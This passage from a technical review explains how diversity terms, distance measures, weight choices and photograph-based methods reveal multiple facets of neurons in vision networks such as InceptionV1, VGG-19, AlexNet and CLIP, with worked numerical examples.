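Although the term comes from work on textures, it can produce four kinds of object rather than four textures, because the matrices also contain a great deal of information about objects. Gatys and colleagues showed this by training a linear classifier on the Gram matrices from the last pooling layer. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 87.7 per cent of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. A comparison in a late layer can therefore distinguish a cat from a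 car. In an early layer, where channels respond to edges and simple patterns, it would mostly distinguish textures and colours.

The term can also retain a little information about position. One source image that Gatys and colleagues used had a yellow box near the bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near that corner in the synthesised texture. They traced this to channels that are strongly active only along the borders of the image, probably because the network pads its maps with zeros.

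The term also penalises batches of similar blends. If four images each mix cats and cars in equal parts, their Gram matrices are nearly the same and the penalty is high. The penalty is lower if some images show only cats and the others only cars, provided that the layer has channels that respond differently to cats and cars. However, many other changes, including changes to the background, also lower the similarity, because the matrix covers every channel in the layer. The channel under study contributes only one row and one column.

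### Settings and software

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised each image for 2,560 steps using Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size separately for every number it adjusts, at a learning rate of 0.05. They built the image from waves and also removed the correlation between colours. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so they measured this correlation in the training set and optimised three uncorrelated combinations of the colours instead. Each step included the usual random shift, scaling and rotation, a second shift of up to 8 pixels, and 16 pixels of padding that they cropped away afterwards.

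They released their code as a library called Lucid, whose tutorial gives an idea of how much these choices matter. For channel 476 of mixed4a, 512 steps without random transformations ended at an objective value of about 2,420. The value fell to about 1,850 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and to about 1,200 with a full set of shifts, scalings and rotations. Around half of the original value therefore depended on patterns that no longer activate the channel when the image moves or turns slightly. Representing the image as waves with uncorrelated colours raised the value instead. For channel 2 of the same layer, 512 steps reached about 1,190 with this representation, compared with about 810 on ordinary pixels.

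Besides improving image quality, such choices may influence which facets appear in a diverse set, even though the network stays the same. This is because a change of representation can enlarge or shrink the region from which the optimisation steps lead to a particular local maximum, as *Feature Visualization* points out.

The Lucid library's notebook on diversity optimises four images of 128 × 128 pixels for channel 9 of mixed5a and compares them at the same layer. Its objective is the channel's value before the ReLU minus 100 times the library's diversity function. The objective subtracts this function because it measures similarity, despite its name. After 512 steps, a fifth of the number used for the article, the objective was about 745.

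The code in *How to penalize cosine similarity using torch.nn.CosineSimilarity?*, a question on the PyTorch forum, performs the same calculation as the formula for C. It flattens each feature map into a list, multiplies the lists to obtain the Gram matrices, rescales each matrix to length 1, adds up the products over all pairs, and divides by the batch size. If Lucid also divides by the batch size, four identical images in its example would receive a penalty of 300 points, and four images with no active channel in common would receive none. The forum code puts a minus sign in front of the sum and calls the result a loss. Minimising this loss alone would make the images more alike, so anyone who reuses the code should check the sign.

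Lucid was written for TensorFlow but does not support TensorFlow 2, and its maintainers describe it as research code. Lucent, a port to PyTorch, offers the same diversity objective, though its developers call the package pre-alpha. Its documentation describes the calculation as style transfer in reverse, because it penalises similar styles instead of encouraging them. Lucent also runs for 512 steps by default.

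Both libraries normally use the channel objective, which tends to repeat a feature across the image. A user who wants one clear instance per image can switch to the neuron objective. It uses the central position by default, according to Lucent's *Native Objectives*.

### What the method showed in InceptionV1

*Feature Visualization* presents four channels for which the diverse set was more informative than a single image. The set for channel 97 of mixed4a shows four different curvy patterns, and the set for channel 9 of mixed5a shows several quite different-looking types of ball. Both channels are multifaceted, but neither counts as polysemantic because each channel's facets are obviously connected.

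Channel 143 of mixed4a shows how a single image can lead to a wrong description. The simple optimised image contains two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, so a viewer might conclude that the channel detects the top of a dog's head. In the diverse set, some images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. The channel still responds strongly to these images, so neither property is essential, which leaves the texture of fur.

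If this new description is right, photographs of fur should activate the channel even if they do not show the top of a head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked the dataset examples and found this broadly correct. One example was a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur, which supports the new description particularly well because a detector of dog heads should not respond to a spoon. The diverse set therefore corrected the description suggested by the single image. However, a researcher who had started with the photographs might have reached the same conclusion without any optimised images, so it remains unclear whether a diverse set can reveal something that photographs would miss.

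The set for 4e:55 contains cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the channel as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and take such mixtures as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. The cars matter most here because a single image of a cat's face would not have revealed them. Other tests are needed to determine whether the channel detects some property that cats and cars share.

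The details of this set are less certain. The description from 2017 does not mention the cat legs that Olah and colleagues later listed among the channel's facets, which suggests that a small batch can miss a facet even when the method works well. A batch may also appear to show a facet that does not exist. The foxes may be a separate facet, but a fox's face is similar to a cat's, so the diversity term could have produced them by pushing two versions of one face apart. Testing the channel on photographs of foxes would help to decide this. If they activate it about as strongly as photographs of cats do, the channel does respond to foxes, though possibly through features that both animals share.

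The researchers selected these four channels as illustrations. They did not report how often the method finds facets that photographs confirm, or how the same channels look after several separate runs without the term. They also wrote that they did not yet understand the benefits of different forms of the term very well.

### Unrelated eyes and badly divided balls

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge several shortcomings. The pressure to be different can put unrelated things, such as eyes, into an image, probably because an eye excites many channels in the layer that the other images leave inactive, which lowers the similarity between the images. If the eye occupies a part of the image that contributed little to the unit's activation, adding it barely reduces that activation.

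Optimised images are useful because the things that appear in them tend to cause the activation. This link is weaker in a diverse set, where something may appear in one image only because the others lack it. For example, an eye is suspect if it appears in one image of the set but in none of the photographs that activate the unit. The user can check by painting over the eye with the surrounding texture and running the image through the network again. If the activation hardly falls, the eye was not a cause of it. A map of where the channel is active gives a quicker but rougher indication.

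The images may also differ in ways that real objects do not. Two images of one facet might acquire opposite colours that no photograph has. Extreme differences are easy to see. For subtle ones, the user can look for photographs that vary in the same way. If the channel responds equally strongly to both versions, it at least tolerates the variation, but the images alone do not show that it represents the versions as separate features.

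Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert remark that one might want footballs clearly separated from golf balls and tennis balls, which their images do not achieve. All balls share a round outline and shading, so their Gram matrices remain similar whatever the surface looks like, and changing the colour or background may improve the objective more than separating the kinds of ball. The objective does not require each image to show only one kind.

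A user can detect this by sorting the photographs that activate the channel by type of ball and trying to match each optimised image to one type. An image that fits two types equally well is a mixture. The user can also repeat the optimisation from new noise. If the balls are divided differently among the images each time, the division depends more on the starting noise than on the channel. *Feature Visualization* suggests that methods that begin with groups of photographs can separate such features more naturally, but may be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on other data. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* instead splits the channel itself, on the grounds that feature visualisation was not designed to show several concepts at once.

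## Choosing the distance between images and the weight of the diversity term

A diversity term can separate cats from cars, but it can also add a stray eye to one image or leave footballs mixed with golf balls. The outcome depends largely on how the researcher measures the difference between images, and on how much activation the researcher will give up for more of it. Cadena and colleagues studied both choices in some detail. Their method maximises

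Σₖ a(xₖ) + α Σₖ log P(xₖ) + λ · minⱼ≠ₖ d(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum is the total activation of the batch, as before. P(xₖ) is the likelihood of image k under a model of natural images, so the second sum favours images that look like photographs. For this model, the researchers used PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. They set α to 0.0005 after inspecting some trial runs. In the third term, d(xⱼ, xₖ) is the distance between two images. Only the smallest distance in the batch counts, so at each step this term pushes apart only the two most similar images.

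The researchers also fixed the overall contrast of every image at half the average for ImageNet patches of the same size. Without a limit like this, raising the contrast would usually increase both the activations and the distances.

### What counts as a difference

The simplest distance compares two images pixel by pixel. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (2019) reports that this distance is very sensitive to small changes, and instead compares images by their activations in the first layers of a classification network. Cadena and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between the two images' activations, across all positions and channels, in the convolutional layer just before the unit. The unit receives its input from this layer, so pixel changes that don't alter the layer's activations cannot affect the unit and don't count towards the distance.

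This distance behaves very differently from the cosine between Gram matrices in *Feature Visualization*. In the earlier example, image A excites channel 1 with strength 2 at the first of two positions, and channel 2 with strength 1 at the second. For each of the other four images, the table lists its distance from A and its cosine with A.

| Change from image A | Cosine of Gram matrices | Distance between activations |
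|---|---|---|
| The two strengths change places | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| The two positions change places | 1 | 3.16 |
| Both strengths double | 1 | 2.24 |
| Channel 2 responds at the first position | 0.82 | 1.41 |

Exchanging the positions produces the largest distance in the table but leaves the cosine unchanged. The cosine changes most when the strengths are exchanged, which produces one of the two smallest distances.

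Cadena and colleagues needed a distance that depends on position, because they asked whether a unit responds equally well wherever the light and dark bands of a pattern fall. Sensitivity to position is a drawback when the goal is to separate cats from cars, because a batch can become diverse by showing the same cat in several places. The Gram matrix is probably better for this goal, provided that the facets excite different channels.

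Neither measure accounts for which channels affect the unit, so with either one an image can become more different by including something that doesn't affect the unit's activation, such as a stray eye.

The layer used to measure distance also affects how the images differ. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, tested this on units in the output layer of ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup". For each unit, they started with an image that excited it strongly. They then searched for images as far as possible from the first at a chosen stage of the network, while keeping the unit's activation close to its original value. When they measured distance in pixels, the new images differed mainly in brightness and contrast. With a middle layer, they differed mainly in texture and colour. With a deep layer, they tended to show another viewpoint or several objects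 instead of one.

To check these impressions, Tausani and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the stage they had used from a few tens of numbers summarising each image. It was almost always right for the standard network, and right more than 80 per cent of the time for a network trained to resist adversarial examples. The differences in a set of images thus depend partly on where in the network the researcher measures them. A late layer seems best for a channel that responds to cats and cars, since early layers mostly register edges, colours and textures.

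The choice of distance also affects the results in image generators. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, adjusted the starting noise of a text-to-image model so that four images for the same prompt would differ more. They tried several measures of difference, including colour histograms and the features of a separate vision network, and each measure led to a visibly different set of images.

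### One position or the whole channel

Cadena and colleagues optimised the activation at one position, using images just large enough to cover the area that affects it. They avoided the channel objective because it rewards a pattern at every position. An image optimised for the whole channel excites it under any shift, so the image cannot show whether a single unit still responds when its pattern moves.

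The channel objective can also hide a unit's preferred shape. One unit in VGG-19 responded to a circular pattern in the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the bottom left. Optimising a larger image to excite the unit at every position produced a field of oriented edges without the circle.

Using one position also helps with polysemantic channels, because it gives the optimisation less room to combine facets than the channel objective does. But in later layers each position depends on a large part of the image, so blends remain possible.

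### The smallest distance or the average

A diversity term could reward the average distance between images instead of the smallest. Cadena and colleagues argue against this because the images might gather in two clumps. Their example is an idealised complex cell that responds equally to a striped pattern at every phase, wherever the light and dark bands fall. The possible images form a circle, and since they all produce the same activation, only the diversity term determines where on the circle the images end up.

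Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the batch has eight images, which make 28 pairs. If the images form two clumps of four on opposite sides, 12 pairs have a distance of 0 and 16 have a distance of 2. If the images are spaced evenly, 45 degrees apart, there are eight pairs at each of the distances 0.77, 1.41 and 1.85, and four pairs at a distance of 2.

| Measure | Two clumps of four | Even spacing |
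|---|---|---|
| Average angle between images | 103° | 103° |
| Average squared distance | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Average distance | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| Smallest distance | 0 | 0.77 |

Cadena and colleagues state that the clumps maximise the average distance, and that even spacing gives a lower average for more than four images. In the table, however, even spacing has the higher average distance, and the two arrangements tie on average angle and average squared distance. The average squared distances are equal because the sum of squared distances between points on a circle depends only on their centre of gravity, which is the middle of the circle in both cases.

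A weaker form of the argument still holds. An average of angles or squared distances does not prevent clumps, although it does not favour them either. In a real unit, some phases produce slightly higher activations than others, and these small differences could determine how the images are arranged. Using the smallest distance instead prevents clumps, because it is zero whenever two images coincide.

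The weaker argument also applies to the Gram-matrix term. The squared distance between two unit vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so adding up the cosines of all pairs amounts to averaging their squared distances.

This sum can even favour duplicates. Suppose a channel responds equally to cats, foxes and cars, with cosines of 0.8 between cat and fox, 0.5 between fox and car, and 0.1 between cat and car. The cosines add up to 1.4 for a batch with one image of each, but only 1.2 for a batch with two identical cats and a car. The Gram-matrix term would leave out the fox because it resembles both of the others, while a term based on the smallest distance would include it.

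The smallest distance also has a weakness, because it depends only on the closest pair. Some measures for whole sets avoid both problems. One of those that Harrington and colleagues tried, taken from determinantal point processes, is the determinant of the set's table of similarities. It is zero if two images are identical, but it also depends on all the other pairs. In the example above, it is 0.18 for the cat, fox and car, and 0 for the two cats and the car. In a user study, people preferred the images made with measures for whole sets to those made with a pairwise measure. Those images were made for text prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well such measures would separate the facets of a channel.

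### How much activation to give up

The weight λ determines how much activation can be traded for diversity. In an invented example, a batch has two images, and a channel has an activation of 10 for a cat, 8 for a car, and 3 for a junk pattern that looks like neither. The penalty is 2λ times the cosine between the two images, because the Gram-matrix term counts each pair twice. The cosine is 0.95 for two cats, 0.3 for a cat and a car, and 0 for a cat and the junk pattern.

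| Batch | Total activation | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 20 | 20 − 1.9λ |
| A cat and a car | 18 | 18 − 0.6λ |
| A cat and junk | 13 | 13 |

Two cats give the highest value until λ passes about 1.5, when 1.3λ exceeds 2 and the cat and the car give a higher value. Above about 8.3, 0.6λ exceeds 5 and the junk pattern replaces the car. The best batch therefore includes the car only when λ is between these two values. A researcher who tried λ = 1 would conclude that the channel responds only to cats, and one who tried λ = 10 would get a cat and a meaningless pattern.

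A weaker facet may not appear at any weight. If the car's activation is 5 instead of 8, the cat and the car have a higher value than the two cats only once λ reaches about 3.8. By then, the cat and the junk pattern already have the highest value, having passed the two cats at about 3.7. With these cosines, the car appears at some weight only if its activation is above about 5.2. A channel may therefore respond to a facet that is absent from every set.

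The example assumes that the optimisation finds the best batch, but gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. The changes may then occur at other values of λ, or the car may never appear even when it would improve the objective.

A suitable value of λ also depends on the channel, the distance measure and the batch size. Channels differ in the size of their activations, and distance measures differ in scale. Going from two images to four doubles the number of activations in the sum but increases the number of pairs from one to six, so with the Gram-matrix term, the same λ puts much more weight on diversity in the larger batch.

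### Choosing the weight with an activation threshold

Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values of λ for each unit, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48. They kept the largest value for which the average activation of the batch stayed above a set share of the maximum. This share was 80 per cent for their model of a complex cell, and 90 per cent for VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

The researchers chose the 80 per cent threshold because the model cell's activation is at least that high at every phase. With a suitable weight, the six images spread evenly around the circle of phases instead of mostly ending at the best one. Larger weights produced some images that excited the cell poorly. The researchers also tested a model of a simple cell, which responds only when the bands are in the right place, and could not increase diversity as much while keeping activation high. These checks show that the method can find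 a known range of images and distinguish a cell that tolerates variation from one that does not. The 90 per cent threshold has a weaker basis because they chose it by looking at the images.

In the invented example, the highest possible average activation is 10, for two cats. The cat and the junk pattern average 6.5, so both thresholds exclude them. The cat and the car average 9, exactly 90 per cent of the maximum. If the car's activation were 7, the average would be 8.5, and the 90 per cent rule would return two cats, while the 80 per cent rule could still return a cat and a car. A fixed threshold can therefore exclude a weaker facet that some value of λ would include.

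An average activation can also hide a poor image. If five images of cats in a batch of six each have an activation of 10 and the sixth image has 4.5, the average is about 9.1, which is above 90 per cent of the maximum. The sixth image might show a weak facet or be junk, and the average is not enough to tell which. Checking each activation separately would at least expose the low one.

The maximum activation can itself be misleading. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes optimised images for two polysemantic channels in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The activations peaked at 14.3 and 11.7, well above the channels' normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5. The first channel's images were still mixtures of animal fragments, such as eyes, paws and feathers. The second channel's images showed butterfly-like shapes at one step of the generation process, but at two other steps they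 showed only noise that changed with the random start. If a researcher used 14.3 as the first channel's maximum, the 90 per cent rule would require an average activation of about 12.9, far more than the channel produces in normal use, so the rule would reject genuine facets and accept a jumble of fragments.

Comparing the maximum with the activations that real inputs produce would reveal this problem. Looking at the sets for all eleven weights, not just the one the rule selects, would also help, because a weak facet may appear in a set just below the threshold. This takes more time, and Nguyen and colleagues list the extra settings as a drawback of methods for making images more diverse. In their view, these methods had achieved only limited success by 2019.

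### What the method found in trained networks

Cadena and colleagues applied their rule to all 256 channels of conv3_1, a layer of VGG-19. For every channel, the diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance between images in a batch and reduced the activation by no more than 10 per cent. They report a largest gain of 100-fold in the text, but the histogram of gains in their conference version extends only to 25-fold.

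The size of these gains is hard to interpret. If two of the images made without the diversity term happen to be almost identical, the smallest distance between images is close to zero, and even a modest spread counts as a huge gain. A 20-fold gain may therefore reflect the similarity of the original images as much as the variation the unit tolerates. The doubling for the least tolerant units is better evidence that separate runs understate the range of images that excite a unit.

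To find out whether this tolerance comes from training, the researchers repeated the procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights. They rescaled the activations and distances so that both equalled 1 in each network when λ was zero. The units with random weights allowed much less added variety before their activation fell, and the same was true in every other layer of VGG-19 they examined. This makes it unlikely that the architecture alone accounts for the variety, or that the diversity term would produce equally varied images for any network. The control does not show whether later layers use the variation, or whether it corresponds to more than one feature.

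The images suggested two kinds of tolerance. Some units detect a texture. One, for example, responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the position and orientation of the lines or the colour of the background. Other units detect a shape at a certain place but tolerate small deformations. One responded to circular patterns of various sizes and colours in the lower half of its area.

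The researchers measured each kind of tolerance separately. For textures, they optimised a large image so that crops from anywhere in it would excite the unit, and compared the activations for the crops with those for the original batch. For shapes, they averaged every pair of images in a batch (15 pairs for six images) and tested whether the averages still excited the unit. Units that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

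In the averaging test, a fall in activation is not enough to show that two images belong to separate features. The average of a cat and a car would probably excite a polysemantic channel less than either image does, but the average of two grids with different orientations also excites a texture detector poorly, although both grids show the same feature.

In the early layers of ResNet-50, which was also trained on ImageNet, the images were less diverse on average at the 90 per cent threshold. Almost no units behaved like the texture detectors in VGG-19, but many tolerated small deformations. The method can thus reveal a difference between two networks that a single optimised image per unit would not show. Because of such differences, findings about one architecture may not apply to another.

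Cadena and colleagues describe only examples of variation within a single feature, such as a grid in different positions. They examined early and middle layers and did not test the method on channels known to respond to unrelated things. Many small steps can connect two positions of a grid while the activation stays high, so the diversity term can gradually push images from one position towards the other. When a channel responds to two things with no such path between them, such as cats and cars, the batch probably has to divide between them early on, while the images are still close to noise.

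### Later versions of the method

The method has since been used mainly in neuroscience. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in mice viewing photographs and trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. They then used the network to make 20 varied images for each neuron. They still used the smallest distance between images, also to prevent clumps, but measured it in pixels.

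They also changed how the objective treats activation. Under the objective of Cadena and colleagues, a more varied image has to make up for any activation it loses. Under the new one, an image is penalised only while its predicted response is below 85 per cent of the response to the neuron's best image, and it gains nothing from exceeding that level. In the invented example, a threshold of 80 per cent would make the car as acceptable as the cat, so the best batch would include the car even at a very small λ. The 85 per cent threshold would exclude it.

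Ding and colleagues then chose the largest λ for which every image stayed above 85 per cent. A limit on the average would have allowed one poor image among several good ones. The images also worked on real neurons. When the team showed them to the same mice, the neurons' average response was 75 per cent of the response to their best images, somewhat below the predicted 85 per cent.

The choice of distance mattered less for Ding and colleagues than for Tausani and colleagues. When they compared images by the responses the images would produce across all the recorded neurons, instead of by pixels, the results closely resembled those from the pixel distance. This may be because the neurons respond to fairly simple patterns in a small part of the view. A channel that responds to whole objects allows many more kinds of change.

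Their starting point could also cause problems for a polysemantic channel. The 20 images begin as copies of the neuron's best image with different noise added. If that image shows a cat, all the copies begin as cats, and the optimisation may never produce a car. Ding and colleagues found that starting from pure noise led to similar images for their neurons, but it would be safer for a channel that may have unrelated facets.

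Many of the mouse neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of the area combined with any piece of a certain texture in the other. They differ from a channel that responds to either cats or cars, because they respond fully only when both parts are present. Removing the fixed part from the best image reduced the response to 74 per cent, and removing the texture reduced it to 33 per cent.

Tausani and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by treating distance from the starting image and change in activation as two separate goals. They search for images that no other image beats on both, which gives the user a range of compromises to choose from. The method also needs no gradients, because it improves images by a form of simulated evolution. But the images are not always strong examples of what the unit detects. When distance was measured in pixels, activation fell by 34 per cent on average.

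Any fixed number of images can leave gaps. *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small network to produce a continuous family of images, building on the method in *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues). The network maps each point on a circle to an image. Its objective rewards high activation, similarity between images from neighbouring points and differences between images from distant ones. A weight λ again balances activation against the other two goals.

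For a complex cell, gradually changing one parameter moves the stripes through every phase. A channel that responds to cats and cars would be harder to describe this way, because a continuous family of images containing both would have to include images that are partly cat and partly car, and these might barely activate the channel.

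## Starting from groups of real images or sampling from a model of natural images

With a diversity term, the optimisation has to find a channel's facets without guidance, and it can miss a weak facet or add content that the channel does not respond to. Researchers can instead use information from real images. They can sort photographs into groups and make one image per group, steer the optimisation towards a chosen kind of content, or use a model of natural images to keep the results realistic. These methods usually produce clearer images, but more of each image comes from outside the network.

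### One image for each group of photographs

Multifaceted feature visualisation, the method that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2016, differs from ordinary activation maximisation mainly in its starting image. For the output neuron of a category such as "bell pepper", it has seven steps:

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the category.
2. Run each photograph through the network and record its code, the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer.
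3. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of activations that vary most across the photographs.
4. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that puts photographs with similar codes close together.
5. Divide the map into ten groups with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
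6. In each group, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
7. Run activation maximisation from this average instead of from noise.

The average is a blurred image that keeps little more than the colours and rough layout of its group. Nguyen and colleagues also tried averaging 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs, but 15 worked best. The objective in the last step has no term that keeps the image close to its group, so the optimisation can move away from the group.

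A hidden unit has no category of its own, so the researchers used the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most. A set this large is more likely to include a weaker facet than the usual set of nine. The researchers took the codes from the unit's own layer. In a convolutional layer, a code consists of the activations of all channels at one position, which makes 384 numbers in the third layer of their network.

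### What the groups revealed in AlexNet

Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to a close variant of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. For "grocery store", the images included a scene with a cashier as well as produce and a storefront. For "bell pepper", they included a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. For "bow tie", they included a tie on a white background, one or two people wearing ties, and cats wearing them.

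Some images activated another category more strongly than their own. The network classified two of the "grocery store" images as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. This matches the photographs, many of which show rows of fruit.

In the first two layers, the researchers noticed no differences between the images for one unit. From the third layer on, the images differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers also in the number and kind of objects. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they do not show how common such units are.

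The facets of an output neuron belong to one category, so hidden neurons are more relevant to polysemanticity. One neuron in the first fully connected layer responded to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The optimisation produced much the same image, resembling a turtle with goggles, even when it started from an average of faces or cars.

Nguyen and colleagues considered several explanations. The neuron might respond to several unrelated things, to an abstract idea such as "something underwater", or to a round outline like that of goggles, which most of the photographs contain. Two methods for marking the pixels responsible for the activation did not settle the question. The similar results from different starts could come from a single shared feature, or from one of several facets being the easiest to reach from every start.

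### How much the groups and the start decide

K-means returns exactly as many groups as the user requests. As with the number of images in a batch, too few groups will merge facets, and too many will split one facet into groups that may look like separate facets. Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number automatically as an open question.

The codes also include every unit in the layer, so the groups may differ in ways that the unit under study ignores. Several groups for the "fishing reel" neuron, for example, differed mainly in background, which was white, dark, ocean blue or forest green. The resulting images had these backgrounds too, but this does not show that the neuron distinguishes between them.

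Nguyen and colleagues studied the effect of the starting image by blending pairs of photographs from different groups in varying proportions and starting an optimisation from each blend. The result usually showed one facet or the other instead of a mixture. For "ostrich", the two facets were large heads against a blue sky and distant birds on a grassy plain. The starting image influenced which facet appeared, but the optimisation redrew the details and often changed the number of birds.

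In other cases the optimisation did not preserve what the starting image showed. When it began with a stuffed or cut pepper, it seemed to produce a whole one. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned to associate the stuffing with bell peppers, that the two kinds of pepper look too similar for the starting image to determine which one appears, or that whole peppers are so common that the optimisation produces them from many starting images. The "ostrich" neuron also responded to some photographs of other animals, but the optimisation still produced ostriches when it started from the average of a group made up mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes.

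An optimised image that stays close to its start is weak evidence about the unit, because its content may have come from the photographs. An image that moves away reveals more about what the unit prefers, but it does not show that the unit ignores the original content, since the photographs of other animals did activate the "ostrich" neuron. Similarly, an optimisation that starts from an average of cars could drift towards a cat if the channel responds to both but more strongly to cats. A useful check would be to start from averages of photographs that barely activate the unit. If their colours and layout also remain in the optimised images, the start has too much influence.

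### Closing some of the paths through the network

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) had already separated different appearances of a category by restricting the network instead of the starting image. For a given image, ReLUs set some units to zero, and the gradient flows back only through the others. The researchers chose which units in the fully connected layers stayed active.

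In one version, they grouped photographs of a category by their activations in the last hidden layer and kept only the units associated with one group. The resulting images differed in scale, angle, colour or content. In another version, they switched off a random half of the units in the two hidden layers, much like dropout, a common training technique. Switching off different units produced different poses, species or layouts, while changing the random start had less effect.

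The researchers also limited the objective to parts of the 6 × 6 grid that feeds the fully connected layers. "Terrier" produced dog heads everywhere, while "monastery" produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

In the version with random selections, photographs do not determine which appearance emerges, but they still influence the colours. Wei and colleagues pulled each small patch of the image towards a similar patch from a photograph of the same category. They needed this constraint because images with very different colours can produce activations that differ by less than 1 per cent in the last convolutional stage.

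The method switches off half the network's units, and the resulting network may behave differently from the full one. Nguyen and colleagues note that the 2015 work showed only two facets per output neuron and had no systematic way to find the rest.

### Steering an image towards a chosen facet

A researcher who already suspects a facet can look for it directly. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to images of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable facets.

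To steer an image towards a theme such as text or faces, they first collect images of that theme. They then train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations in an earlier layer that separates these images from ordinary photographs. For faces, they used two existing collections of portraits. For architecture, indoor scenes and nature, they used a collection of photographs of scenes. The optimisation then maximises

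f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, and f computes the neuron's activation from them, so the first term is the usual objective. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each earlier activation on the neuron. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying the two lists entry by entry, which gives a rough measure of how much each earlier activation contributes. The probe's weights, w, then favour contributions typical of the theme.

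An invented example shows why the gradient matters. Suppose the theme is text and the earlier layer has three units:

| Earlier unit | Activation | Effect on the neuron | Probe weight | Score without the gradient | Score with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strokes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Paper texture | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Spider legs | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Without the gradient, the optimisation could raise the score by adding more paper texture, which is typical of text but has no effect on this neuron. With the gradient included, adding paper texture no longer raises the score, but adding letter strokes still does. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the version with the gradient produced far better images, and suggests that this kind of filtering is why.

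The researchers also replaced the activations in the diversity term with the product of activations and gradient, which greatly improved the images. This change reduces the reward for differences that do not affect the unit.

Steering can reveal a facet only if someone thinks to try a suitable theme, so it could miss the cars in a channel for cats and cars. It also produces an image for every theme, even if the unit doesn't respond to it. For a cat detector, a text theme would reward whichever of the detector's inputs are most typical of text, so the image might contain whiskers that look like letters. Researchers can check a facet by measuring how strongly real images of the theme activate the unit.

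### Keeping an image close to natural images

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which prevents the unnatural speckle of plain optimisation but does not select a facet. MACO describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (the strength of its light and dark bands) and a phase (their position). It keeps the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimises only the phases.

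Fixing the magnitudes of the waves that make up an image prevents speckle, which appears when the finest waves become too strong. This does not require a separate image generator. The constraint sets about half of the numbers that describe the image. The magnitudes are the same for every unit, so they cannot contain the outline of a cat or a car, but the optimisation can still draw both in one image.

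The constraint also cannot make up for a poor choice of units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used MACO to make images for the six units that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the network assigned these images to the predicted category. ResNet-50 did so in 92 per cent of cases, but a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, did so in only 11 per cent. Optimising images for features from a sparse autoencoder, instead of for the network's own units, raised the transformer's figure to 99 per cent but lowered ResNet-50's to 83 per cent.

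*VITAL* (2025) relies much more on photographs. For a hidden neuron, the method cuts training photographs into patches and selects the 50 that activate the neuron most, with no two from the same photograph. It then makes an image whose activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of the patches.

The method compares the distributions by sorting each channel's activations and matching them by rank. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions of the new image are 3, 0, 1 and 2, and the sorted activations of the reference patches average 0, 1, 4 and 9. The targets at the four positions are then 9, 0, 1 and 4, and the mean squared error is (36 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 10. The optimisation changes the image to reduce this error. For hidden neurons, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron, so that background features count for less.

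Like a Gram matrix, this comparison ignores where a feature occurs. But it treats each channel separately, so it does not directly measure which channels are active together. This may partly explain why, as *VITAL* reports, images can lose local detail and have an unrealistic structure.

For polysemantic neurons, the method divides 1,000 patches into groups with k-means and makes an image from 50 patches per group. It has the same problem of choosing the number of groups, but here the photographs influence every step instead of only the start.

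Across 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50, VITAL's images activated the neuron more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activate it most about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for MACO's images. VITAL's images were therefore about as effective as those photographs, as one would expect if the method reproduces the photographs' activations.

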